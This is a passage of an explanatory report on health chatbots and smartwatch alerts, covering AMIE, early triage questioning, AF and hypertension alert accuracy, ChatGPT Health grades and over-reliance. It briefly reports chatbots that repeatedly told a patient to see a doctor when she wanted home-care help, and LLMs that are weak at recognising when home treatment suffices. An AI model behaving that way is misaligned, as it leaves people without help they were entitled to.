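For the 98 patients who attended their appointments, the researchers took the final diagnosis from the medical records eight weeks later. AMIE had listed it, or something very close to it, first in 56 percent of cases, in its top three in 75 percent and somewhere on its list of up to seven in 90 percent. A diagnosis from the records is a firmer standard than a patient's own report, although no test had confirmed it for 52 of the 98.

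In interviews, doctors described spending less of the visit collecting information and more of it checking what the patient had already told AMIE. But in 16 of the 60 surveys that doctors completed, they reported that they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary.

Reviewers who didn't know who wrote each plan rated AMIE's and the doctors' lists of possible conditions similar in quality and their treatment plans similarly safe, but considered the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had the advantage of examining the patient and, in many cases, reading AMIE's conversation first.

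A physician watched all 100 chats live and never had to stop one for safety reasons, but with so few chats, the true rate of such problems could still be as high as about 3 percent. The physician did step in three times with a comment, once to clarify symptoms that might have meant an emergency. Nobody is watching Joan's chat on Friday night, and she wouldn't have qualified for the study, because clinic staff had already screened out people who needed emergency care. The researchers also excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints.

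The study had no comparison group of patients who prepared without AMIE, and many of the researchers work for Google. It offers encouraging evidence for using such a chatbot under a doctor's supervision, but much weaker evidence about using one alone.

AMIE's confidence also rose as its conversations went on, whether or not its final list of diagnoses was right, so a longer interview can raise a chatbot's confidence without improving its accuracy.

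### Advice before the facts

Even in the clinic, patients didn't always start with their real concern. Two had to leave the study because, once they were talking to AMIE, they wanted to discuss a different problem from the one they had booked for.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) describes a "preformulation gap" between a vague or misleading first message and a problem that a clinician can work with. Doctors close this gap by asking about the patient's symptoms and history. In a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final one in 66 cases. Hua and colleagues argue that a test that starts with a complete case skips this questioning, so a good score can't show that a chatbot is safe as a patient's first contact.

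They wrote four cases to demonstrate the problem. One opens with the message "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". Over the next three messages, the patient mentions thirst, a skipped injection for a "sugar problem", strange breathing and a plan to go to sleep. Together, these details suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, the emergency that ChatGPT Health sometimes under-triaged in the Mount Sinai test.

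The researchers ran each case on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, once without special instructions and once with an instruction to ask the most important questions first, correct unsafe plans, recommend a level of care and write a summary for a clinician.

| What the model did | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
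| Asked at least three questions about urgency in its first reply | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Corrected an unsafe plan | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Wrote a summary for a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

A patient may stop reading a long reply, like the one to the dizzy user, before she reaches any questions, and then she never tells the model about the insulin.

Only one unsafe plan went uncorrected, because a model misread it. A 60-year-old man with stomach pain wrote that he was going to "drink and sleep". The OpenAI model assumed he meant water and called small sips a good idea. With the instruction, it advised him against drinking alcohol and going to sleep.

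Asking questions earlier didn't ensure that the models asked the right ones. In further runs, Hua and colleagues used a simulated patient who revealed medical facts only when a model asked about them. Before the patient mentioned the skipped insulin in a scripted message, the diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it. After that message, the models recognised the danger and recommended more urgent care, so they had the medical knowledge but hadn't asked the question needed to apply it.

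This is a demonstration with four hand-picked cases, and the researchers judged the replies themselves. They included no harmless cases, so they can't tell whether the instruction would also send more people to a doctor unnecessarily. The models' final advice was usually cautious with or without the instruction. The experiment therefore doesn't estimate how often real patients come to harm this way.

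It does suggest that the first message matters. When a patient opened with "chest hurt", all three models began with emergency warnings and asked questions, even without the instruction. When another wrote "leg sore maybe pulled it", all three first gave advice for a strained muscle, though the cause could have been a blood clot. If Joan types that her chest hurts, she will probably see the warnings first, but if she types that she has pulled a muscle lifting compost, the chatbot may well start by telling her to rest it.

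## Health monitoring: alerts, false alarms and missed cases

On Friday night, Joan starts the exchange because something hurts. An alert from her watch also starts one, often on a day when she feels well. She then has no symptom to describe and only the alert to go on.

Monitoring can be valuable because it can detect conditions that cause no symptoms, which people would have no reason to ask a chatbot about. Atrial fibrillation (AF), the most common irregular heart rhythm and a major cause of stroke, often causes none. TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* reports that in EQUAL, a Dutch trial, 57.1 percent of AF episodes in the smartwatch group came without symptoms, while every episode in the ordinary-care group had them.

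A watch checks everyone who wears it, and most wearers don't have the condition it is meant to detect, so even a good detector can produce more false alarms than true ones.

### From the sensor to the alert

A smartwatch measures the pulse by photoplethysmography (PPG), using an optical sensor to detect changes in blood volume under the skin. It displays a heart rate whenever the wearer looks, but it doesn't analyse heart rhythm continuously, because that would drain the battery and movement spoils the signal.

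*What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* (Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Apple's early irregular-rhythm alert system analysed one minute of pulse data every two hours. If that minute looked irregular, the watch took a sample every 15 minutes instead, and it sent an alert when five out of six samples were irregular. A single unbroken episode would have to last about an hour and a quarter to trigger an alert. Fitbit's algorithm monitored more continuously and required at least 30 minutes of irregular rhythm, according to *Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches*.

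As with Joan's pulse limit, a rule strict enough to filter out harmless extra beats also misses short episodes of atrial fibrillation (AF). Uhe (2026) reports in *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration* that, in patients who had recently had a stroke, the sensitivity of two smartwatches depended largely on how long the AF lasted and how long the patients wore the watch.

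An alert has to be confirmed with another test before it can lead to a diagnosis. To diagnose atrial fibrillation (AF), a doctor needs an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. If the alert is for high blood pressure, the wearer needs to take readings with a cuff.

### How likely an alert is to be right

The base rate is how common a condition is in the group being tested. Suppose 10,000 people wear a watch that checks for a condition with a base rate of 1 percent, and the check has 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity.

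| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Doesn't have it | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Of the 585 people with an alert, only 90 have the condition. That share, about 15 percent, is the positive predictive value (PPV). The false alarms win because 5 percent of a very large healthy group is more people than 90 percent of a small sick one. In general,

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

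If the base rate is 10 percent, the same watch gives 900 true alerts and 450 false ones, and the PPV rises to 67 percent. An alert from the same watch can therefore be far more reliable for a 75-year-old than for a 25-year-old.

A 15 percent chance is still fifteen times the chance before the alert. Whether to act on it depends on what acting involves. By the threshold rule for seeking care, a cheap test with no side effects is worth taking at 15 percent, but starting a drug that can cause bleeding probably isn't.

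### What repetition does

The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of checks. Suppose a monitor checks a healthy user once a day with 99.9 percent specificity. If results on different days are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31 percent.

False alarms on different days aren't independent, because many causes of error persist from day to day. Someone with frequent harmless extra heartbeats or a badly fitting strap will have the same problem tomorrow. As a result, some people get many false alarms while others get few.

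Apple's blood-pressure alert system uses a new 30-day window of data each time it decides whether to alert the user. The clearance file from FDA (2025), the American regulator of medical devices, reports a specificity of 92.3 percent for one window, meaning that 92.3 percent of people without high blood pressure get no false alert. If errors in different windows were independent, only about 62 percent of these people would go six windows without a false alert. In a follow-up of 187 such people, 86.4 percent did, and most of the others got a false alert in the first month.

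That is good news for most wearers, but it makes a second alert less informative than it seems. If some feature of Joan's blood vessels causes the algorithm to detect high blood pressure wrongly, it may well do so again next month. Measuring with a cuff is a better check than waiting for another alert, because a cuff is unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

In the Japanese study *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after "Possible AF" alerts*, Kakei, Senoo and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,820 people aged 60 or over who were taking medication for high blood pressure. Participants used a home blood-pressure monitor that also recorded a 30-second ECG, and were supposed to take two readings every morning and two every evening for three months. The device flagged "possible AF" at least once for 1,700 people. Cardiologists who reviewed the recordings confirmed AF in 220 of those 1,700 (12.9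 percent).

So 1,480 of the other 3,600 participants, or 41 percent, had at least one false alarm in three months. With about 360 recordings per person, even a specificity of 99.85 percent for each recording would produce this rate if the errors were independent.

### The Apple Heart Study

Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues (2019) published the first very large test of a watch's rhythm alerts, the Apple Heart Study, in *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation*. The study enrolled 419,297 people who reported no previous atrial fibrillation. Over a median of 117 days, 2,161 of them (0.52 percent) received an alert, according to *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection*. Among people aged 65 or over, 3.2 percent received one, according to the *2021 ISHNE/HRS/EHRA/APHRS collaborative statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management*.

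The researchers mailed ECG patches, to be worn for up to a week, to people who had received an alert, and 450 returned one with usable data. The patches showed AF in 34 percent of these people. Yet when an alert occurred during an ECG recording, the ECG confirmed AF 84 percent of the time (the positive predictive value).

Neither figure exactly measures the chance that a first alert is correct. The 34 percent is too low because AF comes and goes, and a patch that arrives by post can easily miss AF that set off the original alert. The 84 percent covers only alerts that came while someone was wearing the patch. It is likely too high, because people who had another alert within that week probably had AF more often than the rest. About four in five people who received an alert never returned a usable patch.

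The study can't show how much AF the watch missed, because people without an alert got no patch. A similar study of Fitbit users gives a hint. Johnson and colleagues report that among people whose ECG patch showed AF, all of whom had set off an alert before, only 67.6 percent had an alert at the time. The share is presumably lower among wearers whose episodes are shorter or rarer. Johnson and colleagues conclude that nobody should currently use a smartwatch to rule out AF.

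### Blood-pressure alerts and what silence means

The FDA cleared Apple's hypertension notifications in September 2025. Hypertension is high blood pressure, defined here as an average of at least 130 for the upper number or 80 for the lower. It usually goes unnoticed until someone measures it.

The watch calculates a risk score from pulse data, without measuring blood pressure. It records 60 seconds of data roughly every two hours if the wearer is sitting still (Apple, 2025). One machine-learning model extracts features from the signal, and others turn them into a risk score. The software discards samples taken during sleep, averages the remaining scores over 30 days and sends an alert if the average exceeds a fixed threshold.

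Apple tested this on 1,863 adults without a diagnosis, who also measured their own blood pressure with a cuff twice a day for 30 days:

| Average blood pressure | People | Received an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 970 | 4.7% |
| Elevated, but below hypertension | 308 | 17.2% |
| Stage 1 hypertension | 304 | 29.6% |
| Stage 2 hypertension (more severe) | 281 | 53.7% |

Together, the last two rows give a sensitivity of 41.2 percent, and the first two give a specificity of 92.3 percent. More than half of the false alarms went to people with elevated blood pressure, who may have good reason to discuss their blood pressure with a doctor anyway.

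Apple chose a threshold that keeps false alarms rare but misses many cases. The Japanese regulator PMDA lists the goals set before the trial as 30 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, so a feature that missed two thirds of cases would still have met the sensitivity goal. This choice is defensible for software that reassesses millions of healthy people every month. Apple says the feature notifies "nearly half" of users with hypertension, which is a generous description of the trial's 41 percent.

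An alert is still fairly trustworthy because hypertension is so common. It affected 31.4 percent of the people in the analysis, so about 71 percent of alerts would be correct. For a condition that affects 1 percent of people, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean that 5 percent of alerts were correct.

The absence of an alert is much less informative. Jordana Cohen of the University of Pennsylvania and her colleagues applied Apple's figures to a national survey of American adults. Lin (2026), in *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*, gives their estimates of the chance that someone has hypertension:

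| Age | Before using the feature | After an alert | After no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 or over | 45% | 81% | 34% |

A 65-year-old who has received no alert therefore still has about a one in three chance of having hypertension. Across all eligible adults, the chance after no alert is 21 percent, based on the negative predictive value in ConsultantLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance*. In the invented example with a 1 percent base rate, about one in 940 wearers who received no alert had the condition, mainly because so few people had it at all.

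Because Joan is 58, the absence of an alert from her watch is even less reassuring. After adjustment for weight, blood pressure and other differences, sensitivity for people under 60 was 69 percent of that for older people. The software also sends no alert when it has too little data, so if Joan often leaves her watch on the charger, she may mistake a month with too few readings for a month of normal ones.

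The official wording is that "the absence of a notification does not indicate the absence of hypertension." Apple shows users a similar reminder when they switch the feature on. Joan may not remember it two years later, when she is deciding whether to get her blood pressure checked at the pharmacy.

### What happens after an alert

Alerts can only prevent strokes if people follow them up. In the Japanese study, the app advised people with a possible AF alert to consult a doctor, and nobody contacted them afterwards. Within three months, 23.5 percent of them had gone to a doctor or clinic because of the alert. Among those who gave a usable date, the median wait before the visit was 28 days. Kakei and colleagues cite higher follow-up rates for watches: 35.3 percent in the Fitbit study, 57 percent in Apple's and 61.8 percent in one by Huawei.

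Ignoring the alert was partly reasonable, as Kakei and colleagues acknowledge, since cardiologists didn't confirm AF in 87 percent of the people who received one. But participants couldn't know whether they were among them. Those who felt no palpitations on the day of the alert had about half the odds of seeing a doctor, although the device's main purpose is to find AF that people can't feel. A year after enrolment, 105 of the 220 people with confirmed AF still had no diagnosis from their own doctors. The researchers hadn't told participants what the cardiologists found, so these results show what happens when people have only the device's alert.

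*Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (2026) describes EQUAL, a randomised trial of 437 patients aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke. Their average age was 75. The researchers arranged follow-up in advance. Patients in the watch group recorded an ECG when they had symptoms or received an alert, and trained nurses read it within 24 hours and took suspicious ones to a cardiologist.

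Over six months, the watch group's detection rate was 7.3 percentage points higher, or one extra diagnosis for every 14 people monitored. Of the 37 patients with at least one ECG initially labelled as AF, 20 (54 percent) turned out to have it. That is a far higher share than in the Japanese study, but professionals still had to resolve false alarms for the other 17.

The watches didn't noticeably increase emergency department visits. In the watch group, 5.9 percent of people made a visit, compared with 8.3 percent of the others. The trial was too small to settle this, since its results are compatible with anything from a large fall in the odds of a visit to a rise of nearly half. The results also apply only to people who have a nurse reading their recordings, and Joan doesn't have one.

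It is less clear whether finding more AF makes people healthier. Everyone diagnosed in EQUAL started an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots but makes bleeding more likely. The trial was too small to detect an effect on strokes or deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (2025) summarises the wider evidence: wearables increase diagnoses and anticoagulant use, but trial results are mixed on whether they reduce strokes and deaths, and the extra treatment leads to more bleeding. It suggests that people aged 65 to 74 may have the best balance of benefit and harm.

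The case for screening younger wearers is weaker still. Johnson and colleagues point out that many of the people with newly detected AF in the watch studies had such a low risk of stroke that an anticoagulant wouldn't help them. Screening can work when it targets the right group. The Swedish STROKESTOP trial invited 75- and 76-year-olds to use a handheld ECG device twice a day for two weeks. Slightly fewer of those invited had a stroke, another serious clot or a serious bleed, or died, than of those who weren't invited.

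Follow-up also uses resources that other patients need. If all of the roughly 560 million watches with this kind of sensor produced alerts at the rate seen in the Apple and Fitbit studies, and each alert led to a week with an ECG patch, doctors would have about 31 million days of recordings to analyse. This is an upper estimate because it assumes every owner switches the alerts on. But Johnson and colleagues fairly point out that stroke patients, 15 to 24 percent of whom turn out to have AF, often get less ECG monitoring than guidelines recommend.

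The evidence on anxiety among wearers is much thinner. USC's *An Apple (Watch) a Day* recounts the case, published in 2020, of one patient whose heart alerts led to repeated, needless visits to emergency rooms and doctors. A single case doesn't show how often this happens. T. Jared Bunch, a cardiologist at the University of Utah who wasn't reporting his own trial, told TCTMD that inaccurate readings are not uncommon and that doctors must weigh the worry they cause against the benefit of early detection.

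### Chatbots that interpret wearable data

Wearable data can contain useful signs of illness. Breda and colleagues found strong associations between changes in Fitbit measurements and acute infections, although a chatbot had diagnosed the infections. These associations do not establish that such data can support a sound judgement about one person.

In January 2026 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler gave ChatGPT Health a decade of Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026) reprints his account. When Fowler asked for a score for his heart health, ChatGPT Health gave him an F. His doctor disagreed and considered his risk of a heart attack very low. After Fowler connected his medical records, the grade rose to a D.

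The chatbot had relied heavily on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can use during exercise. A proper measurement requires a treadmill and a mask. Independent researchers have found that Apple's estimates can be too low, by 13 percent on average, which makes a person look less fit than he is. Fowler's resting heart rate also jumped whenever he got a new watch, and ChatGPT treated the jumps as changes in his heart.

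When Fowler repeated the question, the grade ranged from F to B, and in some conversations ChatGPT failed to use his age, gender or recent blood tests that it had access to. The grades from Anthropic's Claude varied less, from C to B−. OpenAI told Fowler that it couldn't reproduce the swings and was working on making answers more stable before the wider launch.

This is one man's data and an early version of the service, so it can't establish how often such readings are wrong. The inconsistency is more informative than any of the grades, because his heart didn't change between questions. No test can confirm that a heart deserves a D, and nobody can work out what a grade means for a patient if it changes from one conversation to the next. Apple's blood-pressure feature misses most cases, but its algorithm is fixed and its error rates are public, so a doctor can work out what an alert means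 for a patient of a given age.

The F led Fowler's doctor to order another blood test, which covered a risk factor for heart disease that neither chatbot had mentioned. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* asks whether a man at such low risk needed the test, or whether the doctor ordered it mainly to reassure him. If the aim was reassurance, the test counts as extra care caused by a false alarm. But it may have been a sensible test that Fowler would not otherwise have had, and his account doesn't make clear which it was.

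Fowler found the service more useful for plotting his data and for narrow questions, such as how his activity had changed after he had children. Joan could likewise ask for a chart of her resting pulse since the spring, but she would still have to check whether any sudden jump falls on the day she bought a new watch.

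## What people gain, and what the assistant replaces

Joan's pulse chart is a modest gain, but she probably wouldn't have made one herself, and her doctor wouldn't have spent an appointment on it. An assistant is useful to her if it leaves her better off than she would have been without it, even if a specialist would do better.

Time is the easiest gain to measure. Using the earlier figures for the supplier meeting, if the agent makes five such changes a week without asking and gets 95 percent of them right, it saves Joan 20 minutes a week after subtracting the damage from the wrong ones. If she spends a minute checking each change, she saves 15 minutes a week, or about 13 hours a year. If checking takes four minutes per change, she saves no time compared with rescheduling the meetings herself.

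Joan can ask a health chatbot to explain her blood test at eleven at night, and she can ask five times. This matters most when the results arrive before the doctor calls. In a poll by the American health research organisation KFF (2026), 28 percent of people who had used AI for health gave this as a major reason. Without the chatbot, they might have waited days for an explanation. A wrong explanation could still frighten them, but the doctor has a good chance of correcting it.

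Chatbots also help with paperwork. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) describes Rich Kaplan, a Seattle man with a rare clotting disease. His insurer had refused to pay for a treatment his clinician recommended, so he had ChatGPT find studies and draft a review of them to support his appeal, which he won. Without ChatGPT, he could have hired a lawyer, spent weeks reading medical journals or given up.

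### Better than what?

The value of an assistant's advice depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Someone in pain might have rung a doctor, searched the web, asked her sister or waited to see if the pain went away. The same answer can be better than one of these and worse than another.

In this invented example, 1,000 people consult an assistant about their symptoms, and 20 of them have an emergency. Without the assistant, 12 of the 20 would have sought care in time and 8 would have stayed at home. The assistant is equally likely to recognise an emergency in either group.

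| | No assistant | Everyone obeys it, 80% right | Everyone obeys it, 60% right | It only adds care, 80% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of the 12 who would have gone anyway | 12 | 9.6 | 7.2 | 12 |
| Of the 8 who would have stayed at home | 0 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Total who get care in time | 12 | 16 | 12 | 18.4 |

If everyone follows an assistant that is right 80 percent of the time, 6.4 people get care they would have missed, but 2.4 people who would have gone stay home on its advice, for a net gain of 4. At 60 percent, the gains and losses are both 4.8, so there is no net gain, even though the assistant changes what happens to nearly half of the people in danger.

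Let q be the share of people with an emergency who would have sought care anyway, and s the assistant's sensitivity, the share of emergencies it recognises. If everyone obeys the assistant, a share s(1 − q) seek care who otherwise wouldn't have, and a share (1 − s)q don't seek care who otherwise would have. The net gain is s − q, so the assistant helps overall only if it recognises emergencies more often than its users would have acted on them alone. Someone whose alternative was to ring a nurse with 90 percent sensitivity is worse off obeying an assistant with 80 percent, while someone who would have done nothing gains from almost any assistant that sometimes sends her to hospital.

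The last column of the table shows what happens if people who would have sought care anyway still do, whatever the assistant advises, and some others seek care because of it. The assistant then causes no one to miss emergency care, so even one that is right only 20 percent of the time would do some good.

Using the assistant only to add care leads to more needless visits, though. Suppose 100 of the 980 people without an emergency would have gone to hospital anyway, and the assistant wrongly sends 20 percent of people without an emergency. If everyone obeys it, 196 people go needlessly. If it only adds care, 276 do, because the 100 go whatever it advises. Those 80 extra visits get hospital care for the 2.4 people with emergencies whom obedience would have kept at home, which is about 33 needless visits per emergency. That is still worthwhile to anyone who considers a missed emergency 50 times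 as bad as a needless trip.

Both changes appear in reported cases. OpenAI describes Ayrin Santoso, whose mother in Indonesia suddenly lost vision, which the family blamed on fatigue. From San Francisco, Santoso described the symptoms to ChatGPT, which warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. Her mother measured her blood pressure, went to hospital and has since recovered 95 percent of the vision in the affected eye. She would apparently have stayed at home otherwise. A 75-year-old man in Seattle reportedly refused treatment for a treatable leukaemia because AI-generated evidence wrongly suggested that he had a rare complication. He died in December, according to Scientific American. OpenAI and the magazine each had an obvious reason to publish their case, so neither case indicates how often such things happen.

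Many users would otherwise use a search engine. In the KFF poll, 68 percent of adults had looked for health information that way in the past year. The gain over a search may be small, since chatbot users in the Oxford trial chose the right level of care no more often than a control group that mostly used Google.

### Who asks, and why

The earlier figure of 32 percent of American adults using AI for health within a year comes from a KFF poll of 1,343 people. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a larger survey from June, in which 34 percent of 3,488 adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults used them to work out what was causing symptoms, 20 percent to understand lab results and 15 percent to help decide whether to see a doctor. Pew Research Center's *American Trends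 Panel Wave 195* (2026), which gives the detailed answers to the same survey, calculates these shares only among people who use chatbots, so they are roughly twice as high.

In OpenAI's own survey, three in five American adults had used AI for their health or healthcare in the past three months. About a third is the safer estimate, because KFF and Pew both used nationally representative samples and their results were within two points of each other.

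The most widely repeated figure is that 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for healthcare questions. OpenAI published it in early January, before it launched ChatGPT Health, so the figure covers ChatGPT as a whole. It is also a global figure, although Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare* attributed all 40 million to the United States. OpenAI had more than 800 million weekly users worldwide, and one in four of them, or about 200 million people, asked about healthcare in a given week. OpenAI has since raised the weekly figure to more than 300 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration*. These counts come from OpenAI's own classification of messages, and "healthcare" includes questions about insurance and bills.

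OpenAI also reports that seven in ten health conversations in the United States take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. This is weak evidence that most people turn to ChatGPT because the clinic is closed, since a clinic with those hours on weekdays is closed for 73 percent of the week, and for 60 percent of the hours between 7am and 11pm. People do seem to ask somewhat more in the evenings and at weekends, but the same may be true of questions on other subjects. Still, ChatGPT is available when doctors aren't, which is a real advantage for Joan on Friday night.

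### Is it a substitute for care people can't get?

A commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* treats the growing use of chatbots as a sign that people can't get healthcare, and not simply that they prefer new technology, according to GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026). Robert Shpiner, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, considers warnings about inaccurate answers correct but incomplete because they don't explain the demand. "The attraction is not that the tool is wise but that it is available," he wrote (quoted in Patient Care Online, 2026).

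The polls give this argument partial support. Among the people in KFF's poll who had used AI for health, these were major reasons:

| Major reason for using AI | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Wanting quick or immediate information or support | 65% |
| Looking something up before deciding whether to see a provider | 41% |
| Feeling more comfortable looking it up privately | 36% |
| Not being able to afford a provider | 19% |
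| Having no regular provider, or no available appointment | 18% |

Each of the last two reasons applies to about 6 percent of all American adults. They are much more common in some groups. The cost of care was cited by 32 percent of users with household incomes below $40,000, and 38 percent of users under 30 had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. The totals may understate the problem, since someone may want a quick answer because her doctor has no appointment for three weeks.

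Poor access to care seems to explain why some people rely on a chatbot, but not why most people use one. If it were the main cause, people with the worst access should use chatbots most. Kikuchi and her colleagues found that 48 percent of upper-income adults used them for health, compared with 28 percent of lower-income adults. This gap probably reflects who uses chatbots at all, since general use follows a similar demographic pattern. In KFF's poll, insured and uninsured people were about equally likely to use AI for physical health. The uninsured used it more only for mental health, at 30 percent compared with 14 percent of the insured.

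The people who use chatbots most may not be the ones who gain most. The s − q rule suggests that the largest gains go to people who would otherwise have done nothing, many of whom have no doctor to call. But they can benefit from advice to seek care only if they can follow it. Suppose 4 of the 8 people who would have stayed at home in the invented example couldn't pay for or reach a hospital. The assistant then sends only 3.2 of the 8 to hospital instead of 6.4. It still leads 2.4 people who would have gone to stay at home, so its net benefit falls from 4 people to 0.8.

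OpenAI acknowledges that AI will not reopen a closed hospital, but it reports more than 580,000 health messages a week from American "hospital deserts", places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. However, the state totals it gives for a sample month add up to only about 555,000, so either those totals are weekly or the 580,000 figure is about four times too high.

For someone who can't see a doctor, the most valuable answer may be a reliable "you can treat this at home", and a chatbot that nearly always recommends a doctor is little help. LLMs were weak at recognizing when home treatment is enough in the few studies that Kopka and colleagues reviewed.

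Lower-income Americans appear to expect less from the technology too. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) found that 25 percent of lower-income adults thought using AI for things like diagnosis and treatment would improve health, compared with 55 percent of upper-income adults.

### Help before and after the appointment

A chatbot can also add to a doctor's care without replacing it. Naheed Ali, a physician in Florida, told Tanatarova that AI is a good way to prepare for an appointment but a poor way to end one.

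*More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 patients in China who asked chatbots about their health. The patients had conditions ranging from kidney stones to thyroid cancer, and most made several hospital visits during the study. For four weeks they kept a diary of what they asked chatbots and doctors, and then gave an interview. Of the 587 diary entries about consultations, 478 involved only a chatbot, 80 involved both a chatbot and a clinician, and 29 involved only a clinician.

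Eighteen of the 25 reported that a chatbot had helped them prepare for an appointment, for example by getting them to describe symptoms precisely, track them or bring old test results. This is valuable in a crowded Chinese hospital, where a consultation may last only a few minutes. One woman with ear trouble learned the typical symptoms of a middle-ear infection from a chatbot and told her doctor that she had them. He questioned her, examined the ear again and confirmed the infection. (A patient who has just read a list of symptoms may also start to notice ones she doesn't have, but here the doctor could check.)

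After appointments, patients used chatbots to learn what the doctor hadn't had time to explain, such as how to take a medicine or what happens in a laryngoscopy, an examination of the throat with a small camera. Another woman had put off a gynaecological examination because she feared being judged. She went for the examination after a chatbot encouraged her, and would otherwise have gone without care.

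The patients complained as well. One found that a chatbot's advice often contradicted its advice from the day before, and another wanted help treating herself at home but was repeatedly told to see a doctor. A woman whose doctor wanted to schedule surgery that day decided to discuss it with a chatbot and her family first. She felt more in control, but whether waiting was good for her health depends on how urgent the operation was.

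These were unusually favourable conditions for a chatbot. The participants' average age was 25, nearly all had a degree, and all had used LLMs before. The researchers began with 42 people, lost 7 and excluded another 10 whose diaries were too brief or irrelevant, which may have removed people who found the chatbot little use. They also paid $1.50 for each entry that recorded a consultation and nothing for a day without one, so participants had a reason to consult a chatbot every day. The study shows convincingly how a chatbot can help a patient prepare, but not how many patients would benefit.

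### Do users end up healthier?

Surveys don't easily show whether people use chatbots alongside medical care or instead of it. In KFF's poll, 58 percent of those who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider. The rest include people whom a chatbot correctly reassured, people whom it wrongly reassured and people who would not have gone anyway. Overall usage figures can't rule out substitution either, because someone who sees a doctor about her knee may still skip a visit about her chest on a chatbot's advice. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) nonetheless treats it as reassuring that about 80 percent of adults still consult health professionals, compared with about 30 percent who consult AI.

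In the KFF poll, 92 percent of users were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers they got about their physical health, though only 19 percent were very satisfied. Satisfaction is a poor measure of benefit, because people who are wrongly reassured by a chatbot will also be satisfied until they get worse.

A better test would randomly give some people access to a chatbot, then compare their health, medical visits and time spent with those of people without access. The Dutch trial of a skin app did something close to this, and found more visits for harmless lesions but no more cancer diagnoses. The Oxford trial and Google's Fitbit study measured the quality of answers, not whether anyone recovered sooner or saved time. Cait DesRoches, director of OpenNotes, a non-profit that promotes patients' access to their records, told Scientific American, "I don't think we have any idea how well it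 works for average patients."

The available evidence is largely people's own accounts. The medical reference service epocrates describes a survey of more than 5,500 adults in which 46 percent of recent AI users felt more confident talking to a provider, and people are the best judges of their own confidence. Another 22 percent thought they had identified a health problem earlier, and 19 percent had avoided tests or procedures they believed were unnecessary. Each skipped test counts as a benefit in the survey, but a patient may not yet know if one would have found a tumour.

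## Reliance: why people follow wrong advice

Some people who skipped a medical test after consulting an AI assistant were probably right to skip it, and others weren't. How much an assistant helps its users therefore depends on how well they can tell its good advice from its bad advice. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure this, distinguishes two ways of failing:

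| | The person follows it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| The advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Suppose Ana and Ben each ask a chatbot 100 health questions, and it answers 80 of each person's questions correctly. Each of them follows 80 answers and rejects 20.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Total followed |
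|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 |
| Ben | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 |

Ana and Ben follow the chatbot equally often, so a survey that measured only how often they follow it would show no difference between them. But Ana responds correctly to 92 of the 100 answers and Ben to only 68. Ben follows four fifths of the right advice and four fifths of the wrong advice, so his doubts are unrelated to whether an answer is right. He would respond correctly to 80 answers if he followed them all. Doubting a chatbot more often helps only if most of the answers doubted are wrong.

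Even these counts can overstate how well people judge advice, because someone who was already going to see a doctor shows no judgement by following advice to see one. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that Schemmer and colleagues therefore look at cases where the person's first view conflicts with the advice and one of the two is correct. They measure how often people who start with a wrong view accept correct advice, and how often people who start with a correct view reject wrong advice.

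*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) applies both measures to doctors using an LLM. When the doctors had been wrong and the LLM's advice was right, they accepted it 64.3 percent of the time. When they had been right and the advice was wrong, they resisted it 64.6 percent of the time, giving up their right answer in about one in three of these cases.

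### What makes wrong advice convincing

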